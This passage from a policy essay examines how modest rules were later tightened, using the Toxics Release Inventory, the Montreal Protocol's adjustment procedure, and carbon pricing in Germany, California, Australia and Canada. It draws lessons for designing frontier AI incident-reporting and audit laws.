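The defenders' success depended partly on elections. Their objections had not stopped the rule under President George W. Bush. By March 2009 Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, and the new administration might have withdrawn the rule without any campaign. But the inventory had support in both parties. Six senators, including both main candidates for president in 2008, Barack Obama and John McCain, had signed a letter against the proposals. Congress also acted within eight weeks of Obama's inauguration, during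 a financial crisis, on a technical matter that few voters had heard of. It probably would not have done so if nobody had kept asking.

The defenders also faced fairly weak opposition. Only seven of the companies that filed reports wrote to support the proposals, along with 22 industry associations, and some of those complained that the savings were too small to matter. Companies with more to gain from secrecy would presumably have fought harder to keep the 2006 rule.

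### Effects on companies

Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994. Many people credited the inventory, but the fall may have had other causes.

The clearest evidence that the data had an effect comes from the day the EPA first published them, in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the more pollution a company had reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about its releases. Hamilton also compared each company's share price with the price predicted from movements in the overall market. On the first day, the shares of reporting companies fell below the prediction by an average of $4.1 million in market value per company. The factories were no dirtier that day, so the loss must have come from what investors had learned about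 them, and perhaps from the lawsuits or regulation they now expected.

Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the inventory was published later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Managers may have acted to reassure shareholders, but these companies might have improved faster than their competitors anyway. A company that shocks investors is likely to be unusually dirty for its industry, and may have cheap ways to clean up that its competitors have already used.

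Newspapers may have kept some pressure on plants to cut their emissions. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and emitted less. This fits the idea that companies clean up to avoid bad publicity, although places with many newspapers may also have stricter local officials or more active residents.

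Bui's own study raises doubts about how much of the fall disclosure caused. She linked the inventory to census data on individual oil refineries and used differences in regulation between states to separate possible causes. Her results suggest that the refineries' cuts may have been a by-product of conventional limits on other pollutants. Equipment installed to meet those limits may also capture some toxic chemicals.

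Homebuyers seem to have reacted much less than investors did. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer ruled out that even large declines in reported releases raised Massachusetts house prices by more than 0.5 percent. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland later studied the effects of the EPA's 1998 decision to add several heavily polluting industries to the inventory. They found that news coverage of the new figures lowered house prices, but only within half a mile of plants that reported releasing more than 100 tons. Most residents probably benefited from the inventory through groups and journalists who read it for them, which may be why those groups did so much to defend it.

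### How far to trust the reported decline

Companies write their own reports and often estimate their releases. In one method the National Academies describe, a factory subtracts the amount of a chemical that left in its products from the amount it bought. A small error in either number can produce a large error in the difference. Suppose a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent and estimates that it sold 990,000 pounds of it in paint. It would report 10,000 pounds as lost. If the paint actually contained 985,000 pounds, an error of about half a percent, the factory lost 15,000 pounds. A change in how the factory estimates could therefore make its releases appear to fall by a third when they had stayed the same.

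De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Companies reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show matching declines. De Marchi and Hamilton also tested whether the reported numbers followed Benford's law. Under this pattern, which appears in many sets of measurements that span a wide range, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Numbers that people make up or guess often depart from it. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which gives some reason to doubt them.

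These findings support the conclusion that, for some chemicals, true releases fell less than reported releases. They do not give a reliable figure for how much of the decline across the whole inventory was only on paper. If reported releases fell by 45 percent and true releases by 30 percent, for example, that share would be a third. It is hard to calculate in practice because monitors cover only some places and chemicals, and their readings also depend on the weather and on sources that do not report, such as cars.

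*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied Benford's law to lead reports around a change in regulation and found that their quality had risen. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, once prepared to investigate alarming emissions in the inventory but found that the self-reported figures were wrong. Nobody had noticed the errors, even though the data were on the EPA's website.

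### Whether stricter rules followed

Massachusetts is the best candidate for a ratchet. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act of July 1989 requires factories that use large amounts of listed chemicals to report that use, pay a yearly fee and regularly prepare plans for using less. A certified planner must approve each plan, but the factory does not have to carry it out. The law goes well beyond emissions reporting because it makes factories study their own production and look for alternatives.

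Public pressure from the inventory probably did not produce the Massachusetts act, because the EPA had published the first national data only the month before. But factories had been sending their federal reports to the state since 1988, and the act built on the federal list of chemicals, so legislators could add duties to a reporting system that companies already knew. Illinois similarly added an audit to the text it took from California and New York.

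Bui writes that the inventory's apparent success encouraged states to adopt more comprehensive laws. By 2007 four states (Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York) required facilities to report more chemicals or more information than federal law did. But New Jersey had passed a right-to-know law in 1983, before Bhopal, so at least some of the influence went from state law to federal law.

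Congress expanded disclosure too. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 required factories to report how much waste they recycled, treated or burned for energy, as well as what they released. In 1991 supporters proposed the Community Right to Know More Act. The League of Conservation Voters' *1991 Scorecard Vote* (1991) describes it as a national duty to report chemical use and plan reductions. Congress did not pass it, and no federal law has since imposed a planning duty like the one in Massachusetts. The main federal chemicals statute, which was notoriously weak, also stayed in place for another 25 years.

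The failure of the 1991 bill would be evidence of lock-in only if its opponents had cited the existing inventory against it. Congress had also just adopted much stricter rules for one kind of release, amending the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require the EPA to set technology-based standards for large sources of toxic air pollution. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* attributes this change mainly to the EPA's slow progress under the old law, which had led to limits on only a few such pollutants in 20 years. But the EPA did cite inventory reports of more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year when it explained the need for the amendments, and its air office later used the data to help develop the standards.

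### When disclosure rules improve

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compare the inventory with other American disclosure rules, including those for corporate accounts and restaurant hygiene. They argue that disclosure changes behaviour when people can fit the information into decisions they already make and companies notice those decisions and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window works well because customers see it as they choose where to eat. A table of chemical releases is much harder for a homebuyer to use, but an investor or a state inspector can use it in routine work.

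They argue that a disclosure rule also has to improve over time, because companies find gaps in it and the problems it covers change. They judge improvement by growth in the rule's scope, accuracy and number of users. Rules often decay because the costs fall on a small group while the benefits are spread across many people. Those that improve tend to have organised groups representing users, and some companies that gain from better disclosure.

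The organised groups clearly supported the inventory, but companies supported it much less. All seven reporting companies that commented on the 2005 proposals favoured loosening the rule, and the eight companies that opposed loosening it were food merchants and small businesses that did not file reports. DuPont's advertising shows that some companies benefited from looking clean, but paying to comply did not lead reporting companies to defend the rule.

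The inventory's users relied on public figures they could compare. Frontier AI laws only partly provide these. California keeps incident reports out of the public record, and each developer's published framework is a long document in the company's own words. An investor could not easily use these frameworks to rank companies, and an agency in another state could not base a fee on them. A yearly public count of serious incidents at each developer, in a fixed format, would give investors and agencies figures they could use and might later want to protect.

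## The Montreal Protocol: a modest treaty built to be tightened

The Toxics Release Inventory gained supporters, but the law that created it had no procedure for making it stricter. Supporters had to return to Congress for each change, and they succeeded in 1990 but failed in 1991. In September 1987, eleven months after the inventory became law, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which began with moderate cuts and included a procedure for deepening them.

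The treaty covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine this releases destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

Governments first signed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts. The convention supported research, the exchange of information and the negotiation of later protocols, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol followed about two and a half years later. Its 50 percent cut in CFCs was a compromise between the United States, which had sought up to 95 percent, and the European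 Community, which had at first wanted little more than a freeze.

### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs to a share of its 1986 level. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a government can choose which CFCs to cut first.

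The treaty's parties, the countries that had joined it, tightened the limits in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table combines the 1987 text with the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) and NOAA's guide. The table's dates are for developed countries.

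| | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: freeze | Mid-1989 | Mid-1989 | Mid-1989 |
| CFCs: later cuts | 20% in July 1993, 50% in July 1998 | 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997 | 75% in 1994 |
| CFCs: end of production and consumption | None | 2000 | 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze in 1992 | 50% cut in 1995, end in 2000 | End in 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (a solvent) | Not covered | End in 2000 | End in 1996 |
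| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | Not covered | End in 2005 | End in 1996 |
| HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) | Not covered | Reporting only | First limits |
| Projected long-term fall in stratospheric chlorine | No | No | Yes |

The London meeting dropped the 20 percent cut due in 1993, but it brought the 50 percent cut forward by three and a half years and added a complete ban. Under the original treaty, a developed country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have used a total of 635 tonnes from 1994 to 2003. The London limits would have allowed 245 tonnes and the Copenhagen limits 50, apart from exemptions for essential uses.

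The original treaty's 50% cut was too small to protect the ozone layer because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If the air holds 100 units of a gas, and each year four units are emitted and one breaks down, halving emissions still leaves a net increase of one unit a year. The treaty also let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years.

To show the result, NOAA combines chlorine and bromine into one estimate of how much ozone they could destroy. If emissions had grown by 3 percent a year with no treaty, this measure would have reached nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s. In the projections, it grows much more slowly under the 1987 limits and more slowly still under the London limits, but the Copenhagen limits are the first to produce a lasting fall. The actual level peaked in 1998, and NOAA expects it to return to its 1980 value around 2066.

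The projection without a treaty probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved, since some countries would have acted alone. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* reports an EPA estimate that the protocol will prevent 432 million cases of the most common skin cancers among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, which is probably too high for the same reason. But comparing the 1987 limits with the later ones does not require knowing what would have happened without a treaty, and it shows that the original limits would have failed on their own.

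### How the parties could tighten the limits

The treaty uses the term "adjustment" for a change in the limits on chemicals it already covers. Panels of experts first assess the science, the available technology and the costs. The treaty required the first assessment in 1990 and another at least every four years, and it gave each panel one year to report. Governments must then receive any proposal for new limits at least six months before they meet to decide on it.

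At the meeting the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. The 1987 text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after formal notice, without ratification by national parliaments. In practice the parties have reached consensus on adjustments, but the possibility of a vote gives a government that expects to lose a reason to settle.

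The treaty also made the 50 percent cut the default. The parties could cancel it only by a two-thirds vote representing two-thirds of consumption. Countries with 40 percent of consumption could therefore have blocked a cancellation, but they would have needed more than a third of the votes to block a tightening.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments, which covered CFCs and halons, entered into force for all parties in March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment, which added the solvents, took effect in August 1992, after more than two years. The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months, entering into force on 22 September 1993 according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

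Trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Within a year of its entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to those countries when calculating its own consumption, so selling to them used up part of its allowance. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced this partial deterrent with a ban on such exports. It also treated a country as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted, which gave countries a reason to ratify each amendment.

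These restrictions also supported the adjustment procedure. A country that lost a vote could withdraw after a waiting period, but it would then lose access to the parties' chemicals. The treaty allowed trade with outsiders that could show they were meeting the limits, so the restrictions penalized only outsiders that avoided the cuts.

Poorer countries needed more than the threat of lost trade. The 1987 treaty gave those with low consumption per head ten extra years and a vague promise of help. Once the parties agreed in London to replace the 50 percent cut with a ban, that promise was worth less than the costs these countries faced. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of complying, such as the added expense of building a refrigerator factory that does not use CFCs. If the money or technology fails to arrive, a country can notify the secretariat,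 and the parties then cannot act against it for missing its targets until they have met to consider the case.

The amendment also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The required two-thirds majority previously had to include countries with half of consumption. It now has to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The richer countries therefore gave up some of their power over future adjustments to get more countries to accept the ban.

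The fund also pays for national ozone offices in developing countries, which gives government officials there a stake in the treaty. Donors are still contributing. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Why it happened so fast

One common explanation is that the problem was small. JBA Risk Management's *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe* points out that the protocol dealt with a limited number of chemicals, uses and companies, whereas phasing out fossil fuels would affect everyone. This probably helps explain why climate policy has tightened more slowly. It does not explain why governments accepted only a 50 percent cut in 1987 but agreed to a ban in 1990, since the industry was about as concentrated in both years.

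Substitutes did become more available in those years, and NOAA names this, along with firmer science, as a reason the parties could strengthen the treaty. But some of the substitutes existed because of the treaty. Before 1987, a company that developed a more expensive replacement for CFCs had to compete with CFCs. A limit on CFCs that would tighten on a known schedule gave the replacement a future market. The parties also accepted imperfect substitutes. HCFCs damage ozone far less than CFCs do, but the parties later had to phase them out too.

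DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had spent years arguing against regulation. In 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It may have expected to profit from substitutes that smaller rivals could not develop as quickly. The treaty may also have made the decision easier, because DuPont's foreign competitors now faced limits too. The announcement came six months after the treaty was signed, so it cannot explain the original agreement, but it removed an important opponent before the London meeting.

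The timing of DuPont's announcement suggests that science mattered more. In 1985 British researchers had reported the "ozone hole", a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but its cause was still disputed when the negotiators met in Montreal. According to *World Ozone Day*, from the German development research institute IDOS, even the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss was unsettled in the 1980s. Two weeks after the signing, scientists released measurements from research flights over Antarctica that strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced its decision nine days later.

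New evidence also preceded the Copenhagen meeting. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the tighter deadlines set there to reports that ozone loss was accelerating. Governments might therefore have banned CFCs in the early 1990s even without the 1987 treaty.

They would probably have taken longer, though, because without the treaty they would have had to negotiate trade rules, a baseline year, and a way to count the chemicals before imposing any ban. The London meeting gives more direct evidence, because the same governments, responding to the same science, needed eight months to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty and two years to bring new ones under control. The procedure shortened the delay once governments were willing to act, though it did not create that willingness.

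### How far AI resembles ozone

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, names three conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed: clear scientific consensus on the risks, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements for distributing the costs. AI lacks the first two. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and AI has no equivalent of stratospheric chlorine, a single measurement that scientists can project under different rules. Laws rely on the number of computing operations used to train a model, but better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number.

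Outsiders can also check countries' reports on chemicals against measurements of the air. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a gap between the reported and observed levels of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. No similar measurement would reveal an AI incident that a developer did not disclose.

The lack of a substitute may be the larger obstacle. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body for the most advanced AI research and a ban on such work elsewhere, cites the move from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent. It argues that most current AI development could continue. But refrigerator buyers could accept the new chemicals because they also kept food cold, while a company or army that wants the most capable model cannot get the same thing from a weaker one. A closer equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a reliable way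 to build equally capable but much safer models, which developers do not yet have.

AI partly meets the condition of having few producers. Few models yet exceed the threshold in the US state laws, though analysts expect the number to grow quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, argues that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition than climate change does. The treaty's four-yearly reviews suited gases that last for decades, but they would probably be too slow for AI under many forecasts of its progress.

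The third condition depends on what governments choose to offer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that economic arrangements could compensate countries or companies that safety measures put at a disadvantage. The Multilateral Fund could pay to convert factories because the cost was limited and fairly easy to estimate. The value of a lead in AI is much harder to estimate, and a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security may not accept money for it.

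Some proposals borrow the form of the ozone treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos favour a framework convention because separate treaties could leave the rules fragmented. Under such a convention, countries first accept general obligations and later add detailed protocols. Cass-Beggs and others listed nine possible protocols. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024. But a framework convention does not produce strict protocols by itself. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, partly because scientists had reported the ozone hole in the meantime.

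### An adjustment procedure for an AI law

A legislature could use the same idea in a domestic law. It might require incident reports now, order a yearly technical review of them, and authorise an agency to shorten deadlines or require audits without a new bill if the review found a need. The legislature could go further and schedule an audit requirement that takes effect unless legislators vote to cancel it, as the 1987 treaty did with its 50 percent cut.

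Companies may oppose a bill with such a clause as strongly as if it imposed the stricter duties at once, and the bill would then lose the political advantage of a modest rule. An agency could also use its discretion to weaken the law, as the EPA did in 2006 when it loosened the reporting requirements for toxic chemicals. The drafters could reduce that risk by letting the agency tighten the duties on its own but requiring a legislative vote to relax them.

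## Carbon prices and clean-energy subsidies

The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened one set of limits in steps. On climate change, governments have more often started with one kind of policy, such as a subsidy for solar panels, and later moved to a stricter kind, usually a carbon price. A carbon price makes companies or households pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A government can set the price as a tax, or issue a limited number of emission permits that companies can trade.

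Many economists regard a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions, because anyone who can cut them for less than the price has a reason to do so. But its costs appear on fuel and electricity bills, which makes it vulnerable to repeal.

### How early measures could prepare for a carbon price

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, argue that milder policies can reduce the obstacles to a strict one. An earlier, longer version, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), groups those obstacles under cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and free riding.

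A high carbon price mostly makes energy more expensive if people have no affordable alternative to fossil fuels. A subsidy can attract the first buyers for a clean technology, and manufacturers then learn to make it more cheaply. Subsidies may also help new companies grow, and those companies will lobby for clean energy. Exemptions can reduce opposition from the companies that would lose most from a stricter policy.

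A mild programme can build the agency that a strict one will need. Lawmakers can also choose a first policy that avoids a veto. Taxes at the European Union (EU) level need the consent of every member state, which was a decisive reason the EU set up permit trading instead of a carbon tax.

Free riding arises because one country's emissions cuts benefit everyone, while its factories may lose business to countries with looser rules. Governments can respond by linking their policies, compensating reluctant neighbours, or making clean technology cheap enough that other countries buy it anyway. Within a federation, companies that face different rules in each state may ask for a single national rule, though they could ask for a weak one.

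In this model, the most restrictive current obstacle limits how stringent a policy can be. If clean power is expensive and no government agency can run a permit market, cheaper solar panels alone will not create that market. Similarly, legislators' support for AI audits would not be enough if nobody yet knew how to carry them out.

### Germany and California

Germany's main early measure was the feed-in tariff of 2000. It guaranteed owners of wind turbines and solar panels a grid connection and a fixed price for their electricity over many years. Solar power needed about €500 of support per megawatt-hour at first. The law was partly meant to bring that cost down by giving manufacturers a protected market. The cost did fall steeply, though Pahle and colleagues note that global markets later drove most of the decline. Germany raised its target for renewable electricity from 20 percent by 2020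 to 30 percent, and then to at least 80 percent by 2050.

The tariff also created supporters outside the big utilities, which had been reluctant to change. The environment ministry, which had started with nuclear safety, gained experience too. It had learned about energy from a smaller 1991 feed-in law, and from 2003 it led Germany's preparations for the EU's permit market.

The tariff's success raised electricity bills, because users paid for it through a surcharge and the government had not capped the number of new solar panels. The surcharge rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013. For a home using 3.5 megawatt-hours a year, that would have raised the annual cost from about €126 to €184. The government responded by moving towards auctions, in which developers compete by offering to accept less support. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which together used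 about a quarter of Germany's electricity, from at least part of the surcharge. The exemptions probably kept heavy industry from fighting the law, but they left other customers paying more of the surcharge.

California began with regulation. It had an experienced air pollution agency, the Air Resources Board, and in 2002 it passed a law on greenhouse gases from cars and a requirement that utilities buy renewable power. Under a broader climate law passed in 2006, the board set up a market for emissions permits. In 2010 opponents, financed largely by oil refiners, put a measure on the ballot that would have suspended the 2006 law until unemployment fell. Renewable energy companies and other green businesses helped defeat it. By then some utilities owned renewable plants or had long contracts with them, and they too had come to support climate policy. In 2025 the legislature extended the permit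 market to 2045.

California's legislature also wrote some rules into statute after agencies had developed them, which made them harder to undo.

The Californian defence of 2010 is good evidence that earlier policies can create a constituency for a stricter one. The German evidence is weaker, because most of the tightening that Pahle and colleagues describe was in the renewable targets, and the EU's permit market opened in 2005, when the feed-in tariff was only five years old. They also mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with a stricter carbon price, because the change would threaten their business. A constituency for a subsidy may therefore defend the subsidy instead of the policy that was supposed to follow it. Similarly, an AI auditing firm could support yearly audits but see nothing to gain from a ban on dangerous models.

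### The usual order of climate policies

A few successful places may not be typical. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the same pattern across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), explains the method. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulation, public information and carbon pricing. For each pair of types, they counted how often one was already in place when a country adopted the other in a given sector, such as transport. They then combined the counts for all 28 pairs into a single order of adoption.

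Fifteen of the countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Carbon pricing came last in the combined order and in each sector the study ranked. In 12 of the 15 countries, it also came after every other type of policy.

They also counted the combinations of policy type and sector that each country had tried, out of a possible 48 across six sectors. Countries that adopted a carbon price had on average about 11 more combinations than countries without one in the same year. Adopters with more combinations also tended to start with a higher price.

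Sequencing would produce this order, but so could other processes. If every government adopted the least unpopular policies first, carbon pricing would come last everywhere, even if the earlier subsidies had done nothing to make it more acceptable. A government may also decide on a carbon price years in advance and pass subsidies to prepare for it, in which case the planned price caused the subsidies. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. The link weakened when they controlled for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves.

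*The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (2022) found robust evidence that carbon pricing spreads from one country to another. This may help explain why later adopters needed less preparation. Canada, for example, had a considerably smaller set of policies when it adopted a carbon price than France had in 2003, after adjusting for differences between the countries.

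The sample has two further problems. Five of the 15 adopters are Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain, which all adopted carbon pricing through the same EU decision, so the study has closer to 11 independent cases. The sample also leaves out Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. These countries introduced carbon taxes in the early 1990s, before most of the world had much climate policy, and are the most likely exceptions to the pattern.

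A study of adoption also cannot show whether a carbon price will last. Australia, for example, appears among the countries without a carbon price because it had already repealed its own.

### Australia's two-year carbon price

Australia's Labor government nearly passed a permit scheme in 2009 with support from the opposition Liberal party, but the Liberals withdrew their support. Before the 2010 election Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised not to introduce a carbon tax. After the election she needed the Greens and independents to form a government, and worked with them on a carbon price that began on 1 July 2012. It started at 23 Australian dollars a tonne and covered more than 60 percent of national emissions through 348 large emitters. From 2015 the market would have set the price.

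The opposition Liberal-National coalition said throughout that it would repeal the scheme. O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014) report in *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* that even on the day the scheme began, many experts did not expect it to survive. The coalition won the election of September 2013. The Senate blocked repeal twice, but new senators took their seats in July 2014, and Parliament abolished the scheme on 17 July.

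Electricity generation produced most of the emissions the scheme covered. The table gives O'Gorman and Jotzo's figures for the National Electricity Market, which supplies about 80 percent of the country's power.

| Year to June | Carbon price (Australian dollars per tonne) | Electricity supplied (terawatt-hours) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None | 195 | 182 |
| 2011 | None | 194 | 175 |
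| 2012 | None | 191 | 175 |
| 2013 | 23.00 | 187 | 164 |
| 2014 | 24.15 | 183 | 158 |

Emissions were 29 million tonnes lower over the two years with a carbon price than over the two years before. O'Gorman and Jotzo attributed 11 to 17 million tonnes of that drop, or roughly 40 to 60 percent, to the price. Demand for electricity was already falling, and other policies were adding wind and solar power.

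Emissions rose again after the repeal. The Australia Institute's *CEDEX shows 2015 a year of emissions rises* reports that by the end of 2015 emissions were 5.1 percent above their low in the year to June 2014. Applying that increase to the table's figures gives about 166 million tonnes, so roughly half of the fall since 2012 was reversed within 18 months.

Part of the earlier fall could not have lasted anyway. Hydroelectric dams paid no carbon price, so they profited when it raised the market price of electricity. The Conversation's *One year on from the carbon price experiment* explains that Hydro Tasmania expected an early repeal and generated as much as it could beforehand. The company made a record profit, but its reservoirs fell from 61 percent of their maximum stored energy in October 2012 to 28 percent in June 2014. Companies that expect a rule to disappear have little reason to make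 the long-term investments that would lead them to defend it. O'Gorman and Jotzo thought that, for this reason, the carbon price had probably done little for investment in power plants.

Kraynak, Timilsina and Alberini (2024), in *The Effect of Pricing Instruments on CO2 Emissions*, compared Australia with a weighted mix of other high-emitting economies that had no national emissions policy. Australia's carbon price and its stronger target for renewable electricity together cut emissions per person by an estimated 7 percent between 2009 and 2018. Emissions stopped falling rapidly in 2015 but stayed below the level they would probably have reached without the policies. The study cannot separate the effects of the two policies, but the renewable target lasted longer, so it may account for most of the effect in the later years.

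Greg Hunt, the minister who oversaw the repeal, argued that Australia could cut emissions without the tax. In *Lowest emissions in 10 years achieved without a painful carbon tax*, he pointed to the first quarter of 2015, when emissions fell slightly. But emissions rose by 1.3 percent over the full year to June, according to Carbon Pulse's *Dirtier energy mix pushes up Australia’s GHG emissions* (2015).

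### Why compensation did not save the Australian price

The government had planned to give about half of the carbon price revenue to low- and middle-income households through lower income tax and higher welfare payments. The coalition promised to abolish the carbon price but keep most of this compensation, so a pensioner could vote for repeal, keep the higher pension and expect a lower electricity bill.

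Higher electricity bills were also the policy's most noticeable effect. Household electricity prices rose by 25 percent in the scheme's first two years, and O'Gorman and Jotzo estimated that the carbon price accounted for 10 percentage points of this. Prices had already risen by 54 percent in the four years before the scheme, and voters could not easily tell the causes apart. Prices fell slightly after the repeal, but three years later they were 14 percent higher than under the carbon price, according to the Australia Institute (2020).

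Measures that paid investors lasted longer than the carbon price. The Senate refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public fund created alongside the price. The renewable electricity target also survived, although the government reduced it in 2015. A Coalition government had introduced the target, so it had supporters on both sides of politics. It also gave wind and solar farms certificates that they could sell. The large-scale target is due to run until 2030.

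Carbon pricing for heavy industry later returned in another form. The government that repealed the carbon price set emission limits for large industrial sites, but they were too loose to require much. In 2023 a Labor government used the same system to lower the limits by 4.9 percent a year, with tradable credits for sites that emit less than their limit. A weak rule written by opponents of the carbon price thus became the base for a stricter one, but for about nine years in between, no carbon price forced many cuts. Electricity generation still has no comparable price, and Jacobs' *Modelling the Impact of Carbon Pricing on Australia’s Electricity Markets* (2025) again argued for one.

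### Canada's consumer charge

Canada designed its rebates to be harder to separate from its carbon price. From April 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in petrol, natural gas and other fuels in provinces without an adequate system of their own. It returned about 90 percent of the money to households as a payment that did not depend on how much fuel they used. The charge started at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne, reached 80 in 2024 and was due to reach 170 in 2030.

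In 2024 the charge added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol. An Ontario family of four that bought 2,000 litres a year would have paid about $350 in charges on petrol, and perhaps another $340 on the gas that heated its home. Its rebate that year was $1,120. The charge also raised the prices of other goods, but most households, especially poorer ones, received more than they paid.

Few Canadians who received carbon tax rebates defended the policy. For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Mildenberger, Lachapelle, Harrison and Stadelmann-Steffen surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the charge began. Many did not know that they received a rebate, or underestimated it. Telling Canadians the true amount did not raise support for carbon pricing and may have lowered it among Conservative voters. Party loyalty predicted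 people's views of the rebate better than their actual gains did.

The way the government paid the rebate probably did not help public support for the carbon price. People first received it through their yearly tax return and later as a quarterly bank deposit that was easy to overlook, whereas drivers saw fuel prices every week. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent analyst, also published estimates that included effects on wages and investment income, which made many households appear to lose money overall. He later found that these estimates had mistakenly included the effects of industrial carbon pricing, but by then opponents had long been quoting them.

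The Liberal government weakened its own case in October 2023, when it suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. The suspension mostly helped the Atlantic provinces, and people elsewhere asked why their natural gas did not qualify. More than 200 economists signed a letter in 2024 defending carbon pricing, but the opposition's slogan, "axe the tax", was better known. By early 2025 both leading candidates to succeed Justin Trudeau as prime minister had promised to end the consumer charge. Mark Carney won, and on his first day in office, 14 March, his cabinet moved to set the charge to zero from 1 April. It could do this by regulation, without waiting for Parliament.

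The charge had survived two federal elections, so it had had time to gain supporters. British Columbia ended its consumer carbon tax on the same day, after nearly 17 years, well past the first decade in which Patashnik thinks new laws are most at risk. But nobody in these cases had built a business or an organisation around the rebate, and households could lose it without having to change anything they did.

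### What survived in Canada

Carney kept carbon pricing for large industrial emitters and promised to improve it. Under the federal system, a factory pays only for emissions above a standard for its industry. Suppose the standard allows a cement plant 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide for its output and the plant emits 900. At $80 a tonne, it pays $8,000 instead of the $72,000 it would owe on all its emissions. It still saves $80 for each tonne it cuts. A plant with the same output that emitted 700 tonnes would earn 100 credits to sell.

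This design gives companies much the same incentive to cut emissions as a full carbon tax at a fraction of the cost, so they have less reason to seek repeal. Companies that have invested to earn credits would also lose an asset if the system ended. Voters hardly notice the system, and this may have protected it more than its defenders did. Alberta, Canada's largest oil producer, has priced industrial emissions since 2007 under both conservative and left-wing governments.

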